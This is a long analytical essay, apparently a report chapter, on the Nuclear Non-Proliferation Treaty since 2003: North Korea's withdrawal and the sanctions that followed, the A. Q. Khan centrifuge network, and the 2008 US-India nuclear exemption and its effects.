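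On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would withdraw from the NPT, effective the next day. In its statement, quoted by PBS (2003), it denied any intention to produce nuclear weapons and said that its nuclear work would serve peaceful purposes such as generating electricity. Over the following months it reprocessed the fuel that inspectors had been watching since 1994, which held enough plutonium for about half a dozen bombs. In early 2005, according to Foreign Policy In Focus, it said explicitly for the first time that it had nuclear weapons. It tested one on 9 October 2006.

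The Security Council did almost nothing before that test. *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003) describes how China and Russia resisted any role for the Council, which was also bitterly divided over the war in Iraq. The United States got the issue onto the agenda but did not press for action. The Council met behind closed doors on 9 April 2003, one day short of three months after the withdrawal announcement, and its president told reporters that members had "expressed their concern". Pakistan, a holdout, had a seat on the Council in both 1993 and 2003.

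Diplomacy produced one more pause. In September 2005, in talks with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea, North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear programme in exchange for aid and security guarantees. In July 2007 IAEA inspectors returned to Yongbyon and confirmed that five plants had shut down. The deal collapsed in a dispute over verification, and the inspectors left on 16 April 2009 and have not returned.

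### Did North Korea legally leave?

Lawyers have read the withdrawal in at least three ways:

| Reading | Consequence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea resumed its 1993 notice, which had one day left to run | It left on 11 January 2003 | The treaty has no provision for pausing a notice |
| The 2003 announcement was a new notice | It left on 10 April 2003 | North Korea never claimed to be giving three months' notice |
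| The 2003 announcement was invalid | It is still a member | The treaty doesn't make proper notice a condition of leaving |

North Korea argued for the first reading. It said it had served all but one day of the notice period in 1993, so one more day was enough (Bunn and Timerbaev 2005). Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect. If North Korea revoked its notice in 1993, it had to give a new three-month notice. It may have said "suspended" to avoid this. WISE, an anti-nuclear information service, reported at the time that North Korea considered itself already outside the treaty and had only suspended the effect of leaving so that it could negotiate. But in 1994 North Korea promised to remain a party, which is hard to reconcile with a notice still waiting to expire. A one-day notice also defeats the purpose of the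 three months, which is to give other governments time to respond.

North Korea's breach of the notice rule may not have kept it in the treaty, however. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, points out that Article X words the three months' notice as a promise, not a condition. On that view, North Korea could have left at once and owed compensation to any state harmed by the short notice. He adds that one could also argue the withdrawal took effect only after three months. According to du Preez and Potter, this was the general view in 2003. It seems the most sensible one, because it gives other members their three months whatever the departing state claims.

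The next dispute concerns the "extraordinary events" that a departing state must name. In 1993 North Korea cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and the IAEA's demand for a special inspection, which it said rested on intelligence the United States had fabricated. The objection to the inspection was weak, since North Korea's own safeguards agreement provided for special inspections. In 2003 it said that the United States had threatened it with a blockade and singled it out for a pre-emptive nuclear attack. This complaint was stronger, because President George W. Bush had placed North Korea in his "axis of evil" a year earlier and his administration had adopted a policy of pre-emptive strikes.

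Kirgis argues that the truth of these claims does not settle the question, because Article X lets each member decide for itself whether such events have occurred. International law may require it to decide in good faith, but the treaty names nobody to judge whether it has. George Bunn, who helped negotiate the treaty for the United States, and Rhinelander use its drafting history to argue that the right is more limited. The 1963 test ban required a withdrawing state only to notify the other parties. The American and Soviet drafters of the NPT also required it to notify the Security Council and state its reasons. When Brazil objected that this limited the right to leave, the Soviet delegate agreed that it did and justified the limit by the Council's responsibility for peace. Bunn and Rhinelander conclude that the Council can delay a withdrawal, attach conditions to it or forbid it.

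The two positions are fairly close, because Kirgis accepts that the Security Council could treat even a proper withdrawal as a threat to peace and impose sanctions or use force. But that power comes from the UN Charter, and any of the Council's five permanent members can veto its use. Article X gives the Council time to act but does not require it to do so.

No one with the authority to settle whether North Korea is still a member of the treaty has done so. The IAEA is not a party to the treaty and says it cannot decide who is a member. The NPT has no governing body of its own, and its review conferences work by consensus. Neither the parties as a group nor the three governments that keep the treaty's records have issued an agreed statement. Ford's *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* describes a "diplomatic charade" in which the chair at NPT meetings kept North Korea's nameplate behind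 the desk, because displaying it would have implied membership and discarding it would have implied a valid exit. Either answer creates a problem. If North Korea is out, a member caught cheating can escape its obligations by leaving. If it is still in, it could attend a review conference and block the final document.

The Security Council has made the question less important in practice. Five days after the 2006 test, it adopted Resolution 1718, which demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal and ordered it to follow the rules that apply to NPT members. The order binds North Korea under the UN Charter whether or not it is a party to the treaty, but North Korea rejects it. At the 2026 review conference, its UN ambassador, Kim Song, said that the NPT did not bind his country "under any circumstances", according to the news report *North Korea Declares Itself Not Bound by NPT, Rejects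 UN Pressure*.

### Proposals to make leavers answer for violations

North Korea's exit showed that a government could accept nuclear help as a member, prepare a weapons programme and then leave. Several governments proposed remedies at a meeting in 2004. France wanted a departing state to remain responsible for violations it committed as a member, and to return the nuclear materials, facilities and technology it acquired from others. Germany wanted everything a state had obtained through membership to stay under inspection permanently, and proposed that a member in breach of the treaty should have no right to withdraw. A UN panel of former ministers and heads of government recommended immediate inspections whenever a state gave notice of withdrawal.

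The French rule would have had little effect on North Korea. As Bunn and Rhinelander note, its main reactor copied a published British design, the uranium probably came from its own mines, and much of the Soviet help dated from before it joined the treaty. Such a rule would matter more to a country that had imported power reactors and their fuel. It would also be hard to enforce, because a supplier cannot recover a reactor without the owner's cooperation, and know-how can't be returned.

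The Security Council partly dealt with withdrawal in Resolution 1887 of 24 September 2009. It undertook to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay" and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, which was already the law. It encouraged exporters to reserve a right to demand the return of nuclear goods, and urged them to require that inspections of those goods continue even if the buyer ended its safeguards agreement. Ford, a former American assistant secretary of state, stresses that these measures are not binding. Each exporter decides whether to write the terms into its contracts.

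Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's inspections when North Korea left, proposed a binding version in 2020. The Council would decide in advance that any withdrawal was a threat to international peace, or at least any withdrawal by a state the IAEA had already found in breach. The state's sensitive plants would stay under inspection permanently, and it could not use material that had been under safeguards to make weapons. The Council would then not have to work out its response from scratch during a crisis, while a permanent member protected the state concerned.

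The Council has not adopted it. Ford blames Iran, which has threatened to leave, and Russia and China, which he says tolerate proliferation that mainly troubles the United States. He also describes resistance among the non-aligned states, a large group of mostly developing countries. Many of them regard the treaty as unfair and won't make it harder to leave while the nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals. Ford is an American official describing his country's rivals, and the United States did not press the Council in April 2003 either.

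He raises one objection to his own argument. Members ratified a treaty that allows withdrawal, and a democracy such as South Korea, Japan, Poland or Estonia might have good reason to withdraw if its allies had abandoned it and it faced conquest. He would therefore keep the right to withdraw but deter almost every use of it. In 2008 South Korea joined the United States in proposing that suppliers end nuclear cooperation with any country that left the treaty. South Korea would itself face that penalty if it left, as some of its politicians now advise.

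### Sanctions and their erosion

North Korea has tested six nuclear devices, and the Security Council tightened its sanctions after each test.

| Resolutions | Trigger | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 (2006) | First test | Bans on heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods, and luxury imports; asset freezes |
| 1874 (2009) | Second test | Wider arms embargo, cargo inspections, a panel of experts to report on violations |
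| 2087 and 2094 (2013) | Rocket launch and third test | Tighter limits on banking and cash transfers |
| 2270 and 2321 (2016) | Fourth and fifth tests | Inspection of all cargo; a cap on coal exports |
| 2371, 2375 and 2397 (2017) | Long-range missile tests and sixth nuclear test | Bans on exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles; a limit of 500,000 barrels of refined oil a year; the return of workers abroad |

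The 2017 sanctions hurt North Korea's economy. China's recorded imports from the country fell by almost 90 per cent in 2018, and South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's economy shrank by about 4 per cent that year. Any government thinking of copying North Korea can see that sanctions have made it much poorer than it would otherwise be. But they did not stop the programme. North Korea already had warheads before the severe sanctions began, and it found other income. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025.

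Agreement in the Council ended in May 2022, when Russia and China vetoed an American draft that would have tightened the sanctions after new missile tests. Russia then began buying North Korean ammunition, in violation of the sanctions, for its war in Ukraine. In March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel, with China abstaining, and the panel closed at the end of April. Eleven governments, led by the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up their own monitoring team that October, but it has no UN mandate and no Russian or Chinese members. The sanctions remain in force because lifting them would require a new resolution, which the United States could veto.

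North Korea's trade with China has been growing. It reached about $1.51 billion in the first half of 2026, according to a Hyundai Research Institute analysis cited in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Kim's Beijing visit was a balancing act between China and Russia*. That is still well below the pace of 2016, when trade exceeded $5 billion for the year. Chung Eun-yi of the Korea Institute for National Unification, a South Korean state research body, told the newspaper that Chinese officials always say they observe the sanctions but that "they are only opening the back door".

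None of the three powers has formally accepted North Korea as a nuclear-weapon state, but all three have softened their language. Russia has gone furthest. Its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said in September 2024 that denuclearisation was a "closed issue" for North Korea.

President Trump has called North Korea "sort of a nuclear power". But in October 2026 his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, reaffirmed the aim of "complete denuclearisation" with South Korea and Japan, according to The Straits Times' *US, South Korea, Japan vow 'complete' denuclearisation of North Korea*. In November Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. Trump said there that once a country has nuclear weapons "it's very hard to not have them", according to Hindustan Times' *Nuclear risks, supply of petroleum and strategic security*.

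China's position is harder to read. Kim Jong Un made a state visit to Beijing on 1 and 2 December 2026, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *No mention of denuclearization, Korean Peninsula in Kim's state visit to China* reports that denuclearization was not mentioned at the summit, as it had not been in September 2025 or June 2026. In The Korea Times' *China does not recognize North Korea as nuclear power* (2026), a senior South Korean official denied that this meant China accepted a nuclear-armed North Korea, noting that China has never used words recognising it as a nuclear-weapon state and that Xi had called for adherence to the NPT only weeks earlier. South Korea has an interest in this interpretation, though the official admitted that the silence could send North Korea the wrong message.

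South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, suggested in September 2026 that the United States first seek a freeze in return for sanctions relief. Critics say a freeze would tacitly accept the arsenal. It would resemble the 1994 bargain, except that North Korea now has about 60 warheads, which it would keep during the freeze.

### Why South Korea and Japan have not followed

In April 2003 du Preez and Potter asked whether North Korea's exit would start a nuclear domino effect. They expected South Korea and Japan to stay non-nuclear as long as the United States protected them. But they warned that if North Korea reprocessed plutonium or tested a bomb, Japan might develop "some form of a nuclear capability", with effects on China, India and Pakistan. North Korea went on to do both, but more than twenty years later neither South Korea nor Japan is known to have started a weapons programme, and no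 other member has left the treaty.

Their fear that North Korea would sell nuclear goods was more accurate. In 2008 American intelligence officials said that North Korea had helped Syria, an NPT member, build a secret reactor suited to producing plutonium. Israel had bombed it in September 2007. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor and found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement.

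South Korea has come closest to following North Korea in seeking nuclear weapons. The Asan Institute, a Seoul research centre, found that 70.2 per cent of South Koreans wanted their country to have its own nuclear weapons in 2022 and 76.2 per cent in 2025. These figures exaggerate the demand because the question leaves out the consequences. In a 2023 survey by the Korea Institute for National Unification, about 60 per cent were in favour, but support fell below 40 per cent once interviewers mentioned consequences such as economic sanctions or the end of the American alliance. Specialists are more cautious than the public. In a 2024 survey of South Korean officials, scholars and business leaders by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, 53 per cent opposed nuclear weapons and 34 per cent supported them.

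In January 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol said that South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew worse. The United States responded in April with the Washington Declaration. The declaration set up a Nuclear Consultative Group, in which South Korean officials discuss American plans for nuclear war on the peninsula, and promised visits by submarines armed with nuclear missiles. The American president alone still decides whether to use American nuclear weapons. In return, Yoon reaffirmed South Korea's commitment to the NPT. Two days later he told an audience at Harvard that his country could build a bomb within a year or so, but that the political and economic costs would be high.

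South Korea has since sought technology that would bring it nearer to a weapon without breaking the treaty. In October 2025 Trump approved its plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. In a joint statement in November, the United States also said it would support a process leading to South Korean uranium enrichment and reprocessing for peaceful purposes, which the two countries' existing nuclear agreement allows only with American consent. Both governments planned detailed talks for 2026.

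The NPT does not forbid the submarines, which would carry conventional weapons. Standard safeguards agreements let a member withdraw nuclear material from inspection for military uses other than explosives, but no non-nuclear-weapon member has yet used that provision to fuel a submarine. South Korea says it wants enrichment to secure fuel for its power stations, and notes that Japan already enriches and reprocesses with American consent. But with enrichment plants, a South Korean government that later left the treaty would need much less time to build a bomb.

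Japan's debate has been quieter and narrower. Since 1967 its governments have followed three principles: not to possess nuclear weapons, not to make them and not to allow them into the country. In February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the former prime minister Shinzo Abe called for a discussion of hosting American nuclear weapons, and the prime minister, Fumio Kishida, rejected the idea. In November 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi declined to promise that a revised security strategy would keep all three principles. The third is the most vulnerable, since it could stop American ships from bringing nuclear weapons into Japanese ports. When an unnamed security official told reporters in December that Japan should have its own nuclear weapons, the government restated its existing policy. Most Japanese voters still oppose acquiring them.

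American protection seems to explain more of this restraint than the treaty does. The treaty has not changed since 2003, while South Korean interest in the bomb has risen and fallen with the North Korean threat and with confidence in the United States. Yoon also dropped his threat after it produced a stronger American guarantee. Similarly, in the 1970s the withdrawal of American troops prompted South Korea's first weapons programme, and American pressure ended it.

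The treaty still gives South Korea reasons not to build a bomb. The country gets about a third of its electricity from nuclear power and imports all its uranium. If it left the NPT, it would lose its right under the suppliers' rules to buy reactor fuel, and it could face American sanctions and a case before the Security Council. The treaty is hard to separate from the American security guarantee, because the United States makes both its protection and its nuclear trade depend on South Korea staying non-nuclear. Trump has scaled back joint military exercises with South Korea while seeking talks with Kim, which weakens the reassurance the 2023 declaration was meant to provide.

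## 2003 to 2008: Pakistan's sales network and India's exemption

The threat of losing foreign reactor fuel helps to keep South Korea in the NPT, but it works only if exporting countries stop illegal sales and refuse legal sales to countries outside the treaty. Between 2003 and 2008 they failed to do either. Investigators uncovered a Pakistani network that had sold enrichment technology to three treaty members, and then the exporting countries agreed, at American insistence, to let India buy reactors and fuel while it kept its bombs.

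### How A. Q. Khan sold centrifuges

Abdul Qadeer Khan copied centrifuge designs in the Netherlands and built Pakistan's enrichment plant. In the 1970s and 1980s his agents bought components across western Europe, and according to the Nuclear Museum he ordered twice as many as Pakistan needed. This left him with spare parts, a proven design and a list of suppliers who asked few questions. *AQ Khan Redux*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, describes how he essentially reversed the buying network to sell nuclear technology for profit.

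Much of the trade went through Dubai, where customs officials paid little attention to goods in transit. Khan's main assistant there was the businessman Buhary Syed Abu Tahir. Time's *The Man Who Sold the Bomb* reports that Tahir got a publicly traded Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, to make centrifuge components. He then sold them to Libya as "used machinery" through SMB Computers, a front company in Dubai. Other middlemen came from Germany, Turkey, Britain and Switzerland, according to NTI.

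Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* says inspectors in Libya traced the centrifuges to about half a dozen key workshops. The network chose each workshop for the materials and machines that a particular part required. The trade was hard to detect because an engineer who makes one kind of metal casing may not know what it will go into. The Malaysian company said it had believed its parts were for the oil and gas industry.

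The IAEA's final report on Libya's programme, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), names 13 countries where firms or individuals made or shipped equipment for it. All of them except Pakistan were NPT members. The know-how came from Pakistan, but most of the hardware got past the export controls of states that had promised to prevent such sales.

### What Iran, Libya and North Korea got

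The network had three known customers, and all three were NPT members when they started buying. Khan seems to have approached Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War, but Saddam Hussein turned him down. Laufer (2005), in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*, warns that the full extent of the sales is unknown, and some analysts still suspect a fourth customer.

Iran was the network's first buyer. Its officials told the IAEA that they had tried to get nuclear plants from foreign suppliers after the 1979 revolution, mostly without success, and turned to the black market in the mid-1980s. This account suits Iran, but it suggests that lawful suppliers were refusing. In 1987 Iranian officials paid about $3 million in a Dubai hotel room for a set of designs, according to openDemocracy. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2007) reports that Iran said it received only drawings and some parts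 of two dismantled centrifuges. Iran then assigned three researchers to the project for six years.

The second deal, in 1993, was larger. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2004) reports that Iran received components for 500 centrifuges between 1994 and 1996. Libya had ordered most of them but never received them. The parts were of poor quality, and in 1996 the network compensated Iran with drawings of a more advanced centrifuge, the P-2.

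Iran did not feed uranium gas into a centrifuge until 1999, twelve years after the first purchase. In 2001 it began building a plant at Natanz for more than 50,000 machines of the older P-1 type. By November 2007 inspectors had counted 18 cascades there, each a linked group of 164 centrifuges, for a total of almost 3,000 machines. Iran got a working design but took more than a decade to learn to make it. Without that design, it would have had to develop a centrifuge from published papers, which would probably have taken much longer. Khan's network seems to have affected Iran more than any other member of the treaty.

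The network also gave Iran a 15-page document on turning uranium gas into metal and casting it into hemispheres, the shape used in bomb cores. Iran said it had not asked for the document, and inspectors found no sign that Iran had done this work.

Libya spent far more and got much less. Khan first offered it centrifuges in January 1984, but Libyan officials decided that the project was beyond them. They agreed to a deal in 1991, but a UN embargo interrupted deliveries in 1992 and left much of the equipment in storage in Dubai. Libya tried again in 1995 and in 1997 received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. It successfully tested a single machine in October 2000 and started to install three cascades, but completed none.

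In 2000 Libya also ordered 5,000 of the more advanced machines, and it later doubled the order. Large shipments began in December 2002 but contained no rotating parts. Without the rotor, the fast-spinning tube that separates uranium isotopes, the parts that arrived could not enrich anything. The network also supplied about two tonnes of uranium gas, a tenth of the amount Libya had discussed buying. The Los Angeles Times article *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* puts total sales to Libya at $100 million over ten years.

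Libya also got designs for a nuclear warhead for that price, in late 2001 or early 2002. Diplomats quoted by the Taipei Times (2004) said the drawings probably came from China and Pakistan had sold them on. If this was the design that China reportedly gave Pakistan in the early 1980s, it went from a nuclear-weapon state to a holdout to a treaty member, and only the member, Libya, broke the NPT. Inspectors concluded that Libya could not have made the warhead's components. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control expert quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2008), said "the Libyans didn't seem very competent at this".

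North Korea's purchases are the least documented. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, said Khan had sent "probably a dozen" centrifuges, according to AFP's *Musharraf Khan Supplied Probably A Dozen Centrifuges To Pyongyang* (2005). Other reports put the number at about 20. Arms Control Wonk's *Musharraf On Khan & North Korea* quotes him as confirming Khan sent both parts and complete machines.

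A dozen centrifuges cannot make a useful amount of bomb material, but engineers can copy them. In November 2010 North Korean officials showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, a hall at Yongbyon that they said held 2,000 centrifuges. North Korea already had plutonium bombs by then, so the network gave it a second source of bomb material, one that is easier to hide than a reactor.

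### Did Pakistan's government know?

Khan confessed on television on 4 February 2004 and took sole responsibility. Musharraf pardoned him the next day and kept him under house arrest. In 2008 Khan took back part of his confession and claimed that Pakistani security officials had supervised the loading of centrifuges onto a North Korean plane in 2000 (Ahmad 2008, *Qadeer links Musharraf to nuke delivery*). AFP reported that General Khalid Kidwai, who was in charge of Pakistan's nuclear arsenal, called the claim "absolutely wrong, false".

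Both men had reason to lie. It is hard to believe that nobody in the army noticed centrifuges being flown out of a guarded military plant. The Council on Foreign Relations' *NONPROLIFERATION* quotes an expert who says that Pakistan traded nuclear technology for North Korean missile technology. Such a trade would have served the state more than Khan. The sales to Iran and Libya look more like private business, though officers may have known about those too. Pakistan never let foreign investigators question Khan, so they could not check either man's account.

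### The seizure of the BBC China

American intelligence had at least partly penetrated the network by 2000. In October 2003 American and British officials learned that a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, was carrying centrifuge parts from Dubai to Libya. They had it diverted to Taranto in Italy, where searchers found thousands of components from the Malaysian factory. IAEA officials said the searchers missed another container of advanced parts on the same ship, according to the Arms Control Association.

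On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it was giving up its weapons programme. The Bush administration gave the seizure much of the credit, but Libya had opened secret talks with Britain and the United States that March, days before the invasion of Iraq. It also wanted relief from American sanctions. The seizure probably made it harder for Libya to hold anything back. Libya handed over the warhead drawings and evidence of who had sold them, which exposed the rest of the network and forced Pakistan to act against Khan.

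Pakistan helped the inspectors in one respect, by sending them centrifuge parts in May 2005 to compare with samples from Libya. They concluded that the enriched uranium found on Libyan equipment had come from abroad, as Libya had said. Few of the middlemen spent long in prison, partly because many of the countries involved had light sentences for export offences.

### The Proliferation Security Initiative and Resolution 1540

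President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative on 31 May 2003, before the *BBC China* was stopped. It grew out of an incident in December 2002, when Spanish and American forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen and had to let it go because they had no legal grounds to hold the cargo. Governments that join the initiative agree to search suspicious ships and aircraft in their own ports and territory, and to consider letting other participants board ships under their flag. The United States also signed agreements with Panama, Liberia and other countries with large shipping registers so that it could get permission within hours to board their ships.

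The initiative has no treaty or headquarters, and it gives states no new right to stop foreign ships on the high seas. More than 100 governments have endorsed it, but China, India and Pakistan have not. American officials called the interception of the *BBC China* an early success, while others familiar with the operation said it was a separate intelligence effort that would have gone ahead anyway. Governments keep most interceptions secret, so outsiders cannot judge how much the initiative has achieved.

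UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004, dealt with the weak national laws that Khan's middlemen had exploited. It requires all UN members, including those outside the NPT, to ban private groups and individuals from acquiring or trading in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to enforce that ban. States must also account for and guard sensitive materials, and control their borders and exports. Pakistan, then a Council member, questioned whether the Council should make laws for the whole world but voted for the resolution. Pakistan passed a stricter export control law that September, and India passed one in 2005.

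Each government decides for itself which controls are "appropriate" and "effective", and the committee that monitors the resolution can't punish anyone. The ban defines a private actor as someone not acting under a state's lawful authority. If Pakistan's army approved the North Korean shipment, the ban would not have covered it, though the resolution's rules on export controls might have.

No one has found another network of this size since 2004, but seizing shipments cannot recover files that someone has already copied. Inspectors warned in 2008 that much of the network's sensitive information, including material on bomb design, existed in electronic form, and some members had more up-to-date documents than those found in Iran.

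### The American deal with India

While investigators were still tracing Khan's customers, the United States set out to reopen nuclear trade with India. Bush and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, announced the plan on 18 July 2005. Bush promised to seek changes to American law and to the suppliers' rules, both of which required buyers to put all their nuclear plants under inspection. In return, Singh promised to separate India's civilian plants from its military ones, put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards, continue the moratorium on testing and tighten export controls.

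The Bush administration wanted India as a strategic partner, and many of its supporters saw India as a counterweight to China. Nicholas Burns, a senior American diplomat, told the Senate that India had made nuclear trade "the central issue" in the relationship, according to the Congressional Research Service report *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. India was also short of uranium, and its power reactors were reportedly running below capacity as a result.

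Pakistan asked for a similar deal and did not get one. Bush said during a visit to Islamabad in 2006 that Pakistan and India had different needs and different histories. Khan's sales were the most obvious difference.

The Hyde Act, which Bush signed on 18 December 2006, let the president exempt India from the 1978 export law on seven conditions. India had to produce a credible plan to separate its civilian and military plants, agree with the IAEA on inspections and make progress towards an Additional Protocol. It also had to support a treaty banning the production of fissile material for weapons, help limit the spread of enrichment and reprocessing, and follow the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export rules. The group itself had to agree by consensus. Congress waived the penalties for the 1998 tests but kept the rule that a new Indian test would end American exports.

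India's separation plan of March 2006 put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards, including six that were already covered. The other eight remained outside, as did India's enrichment plants, its fast breeder reactors (which can produce more plutonium than they consume) and nearly all its reprocessing. India could decide whether to open future reactors to inspection. The plan did not cleanly separate civilian from military work. India left out some plants only because they stood near military ones, and the uninspected reactors would go on supplying the public with electricity.

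The deal nearly brought down Singh's government. The communist parties that had supported the government in Parliament objected to a closer alliance with Washington and withdrew their support in July 2008. Singh narrowly won a vote of confidence on 22 July, and the IAEA's board approved India's safeguards agreement on 1 August.

### Vienna, September 2008

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which exporters had founded because of India's 1974 test, now had 45 members, and each could block the exemption. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland objected to the American draft at a meeting in August, and New Zealand's disarmament minister said that members had proposed about 50 amendments. Some wanted to ban the sale of enrichment and reprocessing technology to India, and some wanted supplies to stop automatically if India tested again.

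They got neither. On 5 September India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued a statement on disarmament and non-proliferation, which several governments later said had persuaded them. The Congressional Research Service found no new commitment in the statement. The day before Mukherjee issued it, a spokesman for the ruling Congress Party had said India was ready to test "not once, not twice but a hundred times" if the national interest required it. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, attributed the outcome to "strong-arm pressure" by the United States on the six objectors.

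The group adopted the exemption by consensus on 6 September. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’ Group (NSG)* (2008) lets members sell India nuclear goods for peaceful use in plants under IAEA safeguards, even though India's other plants stay closed to inspectors. Members must still show "restraint" with enrichment and reprocessing technology. The text notes India's moratorium on testing, and any member may call a meeting if circumstances change. New Zealand declared that an Indian test would void the exemption, but the group would need another consensus to end supplies. The chair must also consult India about changes to the group's rules, though India has no vote on them.

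Congress approved the deal within weeks, by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. It took effect on 6 December 2008.

### The arguments over the exemption

Critics mainly complained that India had obtained the reward for treaty membership without joining. At the 1995 conference members had agreed that suppliers should require full-scope safeguards, and they repeated this in 2000. Ashton Carter, a Harvard professor who later became defence secretary, told senators that India had obtained "de-facto recognition" as a nuclear power, though he listed this among India's gains, not as a reason to reject the deal. Singh told India's Parliament that the country would be largely on a par with the five nuclear-weapon states in important respects. The Arms Control Association's *Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2008) called the exemption "a nonproliferation disaster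 of historic proportions".

The critics also argued that imported uranium would help India build bombs, even if inspectors tracked all of it. India's power stations and weapons programme drew on the same limited domestic supply, so if foreign uranium fuelled the inspected power stations, India could use more of its own to make plutonium. K. Subrahmanyam, a leading Indian strategist, recommended this in the Times of India in December 2005, urging India to declare as many reactors civilian as possible, run them on imported fuel and save domestic uranium for weapons. The critics added that the United States might be breaking its promise in Article I of the treaty not to help non-nuclear-weapon states make nuclear weapons, since the treaty counts India as one.

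Others thought that the United States had asked too little of India in return for the exemption. In Arms Control Today in 2005, Fred McGoldrick, Harold Bengelsdorf and Lawrence Scheinman described India's concessions as largely symbolic. India already had a moratorium on testing and supported talks on a fissile material treaty, but it refused to stop making fissile material in the meantime or to sign the test ban. Its Additional Protocol, signed in 2009, requires it only to report its nuclear exports, while the standard version lets inspectors look for undeclared plants.

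The Bush administration replied that three decades of refusing nuclear trade with India had not disarmed it and were unlikely to. Robert Joseph, the State Department official responsible for arms control, called the deal "a substantial net gain for nonproliferation". Defenders of the deal said that India had not sold the bomb to anyone, and that it was better to have India's help than to keep treating it as a target. They also argued that more reactors would come under permanent inspection and that India would have to answer to its suppliers if it tested a weapon. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director general, supported bringing more of India's plants under safeguards and denied that the deal gave India any new legal status.

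India also voted with the United States against Iran at the IAEA in September 2005 and again in February 2006, when the board reported Iran to the Security Council. The votes were useful but not entirely voluntary. Days before the second, the American ambassador in New Delhi said publicly that Congress would reject the nuclear deal if India did not support the United States.

### What happened to the uranium and the arsenal

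India kept the main promises it made. It has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998, and all 14 reactors were under safeguards by the end of 2014. The eight reactors added to safeguards can be credited to the exemption, because India linked inspections to foreign supplies. The testing moratorium is harder to credit to the exemption because India had already kept it for ten years, though India now has more to lose by ending it.

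India soon received fuel from France, Russia and Kazakhstan. Canada, whose reactor had produced the plutonium for the 1974 test, signed a new nuclear agreement with India in June 2010. Japan, which had condemned the 1998 tests, signed one in 2016 and said it could end cooperation if India tested again.

SIPRI estimated that India had 60 to 70 warheads at the beginning of 2008 and Pakistan had about 60. Kristensen and Korda's figures for January 2026 are 190 for India and 170 for Pakistan. India's arsenal has almost tripled since the exemption, as the critics feared, but Pakistan's grew nearly as fast without one. Other causes, such as the rivalry between the two countries and India's growing concern with China, therefore probably explain most of the increase.

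A reactor that makes plutonium for weapons needs far less uranium than a fleet of power stations. India could have kept its weapons programme supplied by letting its power stations run short, as it was already doing. Uranium imports under the deal let it fuel the power stations without taking uranium from the weapons programme, so the critics were right that the deal helped that programme. It is impossible to tell from published figures how many extra warheads resulted, if any.

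### China's reactors for Pakistan

The Congressional Research Service warned that India's exemption could encourage other suppliers, particularly China, to justify sales to countries such as Pakistan. China had joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 and so accepted its rule against selling reactors to countries without full-scope safeguards. It has built or started seven power reactors in Pakistan, five of them after the exemption.

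| Reactor | Construction began | First power to the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Chashma 1 | 1993 | 2000 |
| Chashma 2 | 2005 | 2011 |
| Chashma 3 | 2011 | 2016 |
| Chashma 4 | 2011 | 2017 |
| Karachi 2 | 2015 | 2021 |
| Karachi 3 | 2016 | 2022 |
| Chashma 5 | 2024 | Under construction |

The group's rules exempt contracts that a country signed before it joined, and Chashma 1 and 2 clearly qualified. China claimed that the same earlier agreement with Pakistan covered the later reactors. The United States disagreed over Chashma 3 and 4, but the rules are voluntary and the group could do nothing without China's consent. China never asked for an exemption like the one the United States had requested for India.

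The Indian deal made China's reactor sales to Pakistan much harder to oppose, although China had been Pakistan's main nuclear partner for decades and would probably have wanted to keep selling anyway. After 2008 American diplomats had to explain why India could buy reactors while keeping the bomb and Pakistan could not. Their best answer was that Khan's network had sold nuclear weapons technology, but this argument weakened as the years passed without new evidence of Pakistani sales. The reactors are under IAEA safeguards, and no one has shown that Pakistan diverted material from them. The sales did, however, damage the rule that a country must open all its nuclear facilities to inspection before it can buy reactors.

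### Did any member leave or cheat because of the deal?

No member has left the treaty over the exemption, and none is known to have started a weapons programme because of it. Iranian officials have often cited the deal as proof of a double standard, but Iran began its secret enrichment work in 1985, twenty years before Bush and Singh announced the deal. Syria's secret reactor, the other major violation that came to light in those years, had been destroyed before the suppliers met in Vienna.

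The Congressional Research Service raised a subtler possibility, that members who saw the deal as a breach of faith would refuse further restrictions. There is little sign of a general refusal. The number of countries with an Additional Protocol in force has risen from fewer than 100 in 2008 to more than 140, though some of them might have joined sooner without the Indian deal. The suppliers also repaired part of the damage in 2011, when they agreed that a buyer of enrichment or reprocessing technology must be an NPT member in good standing, which shut India out of the most dangerous part of the trade.

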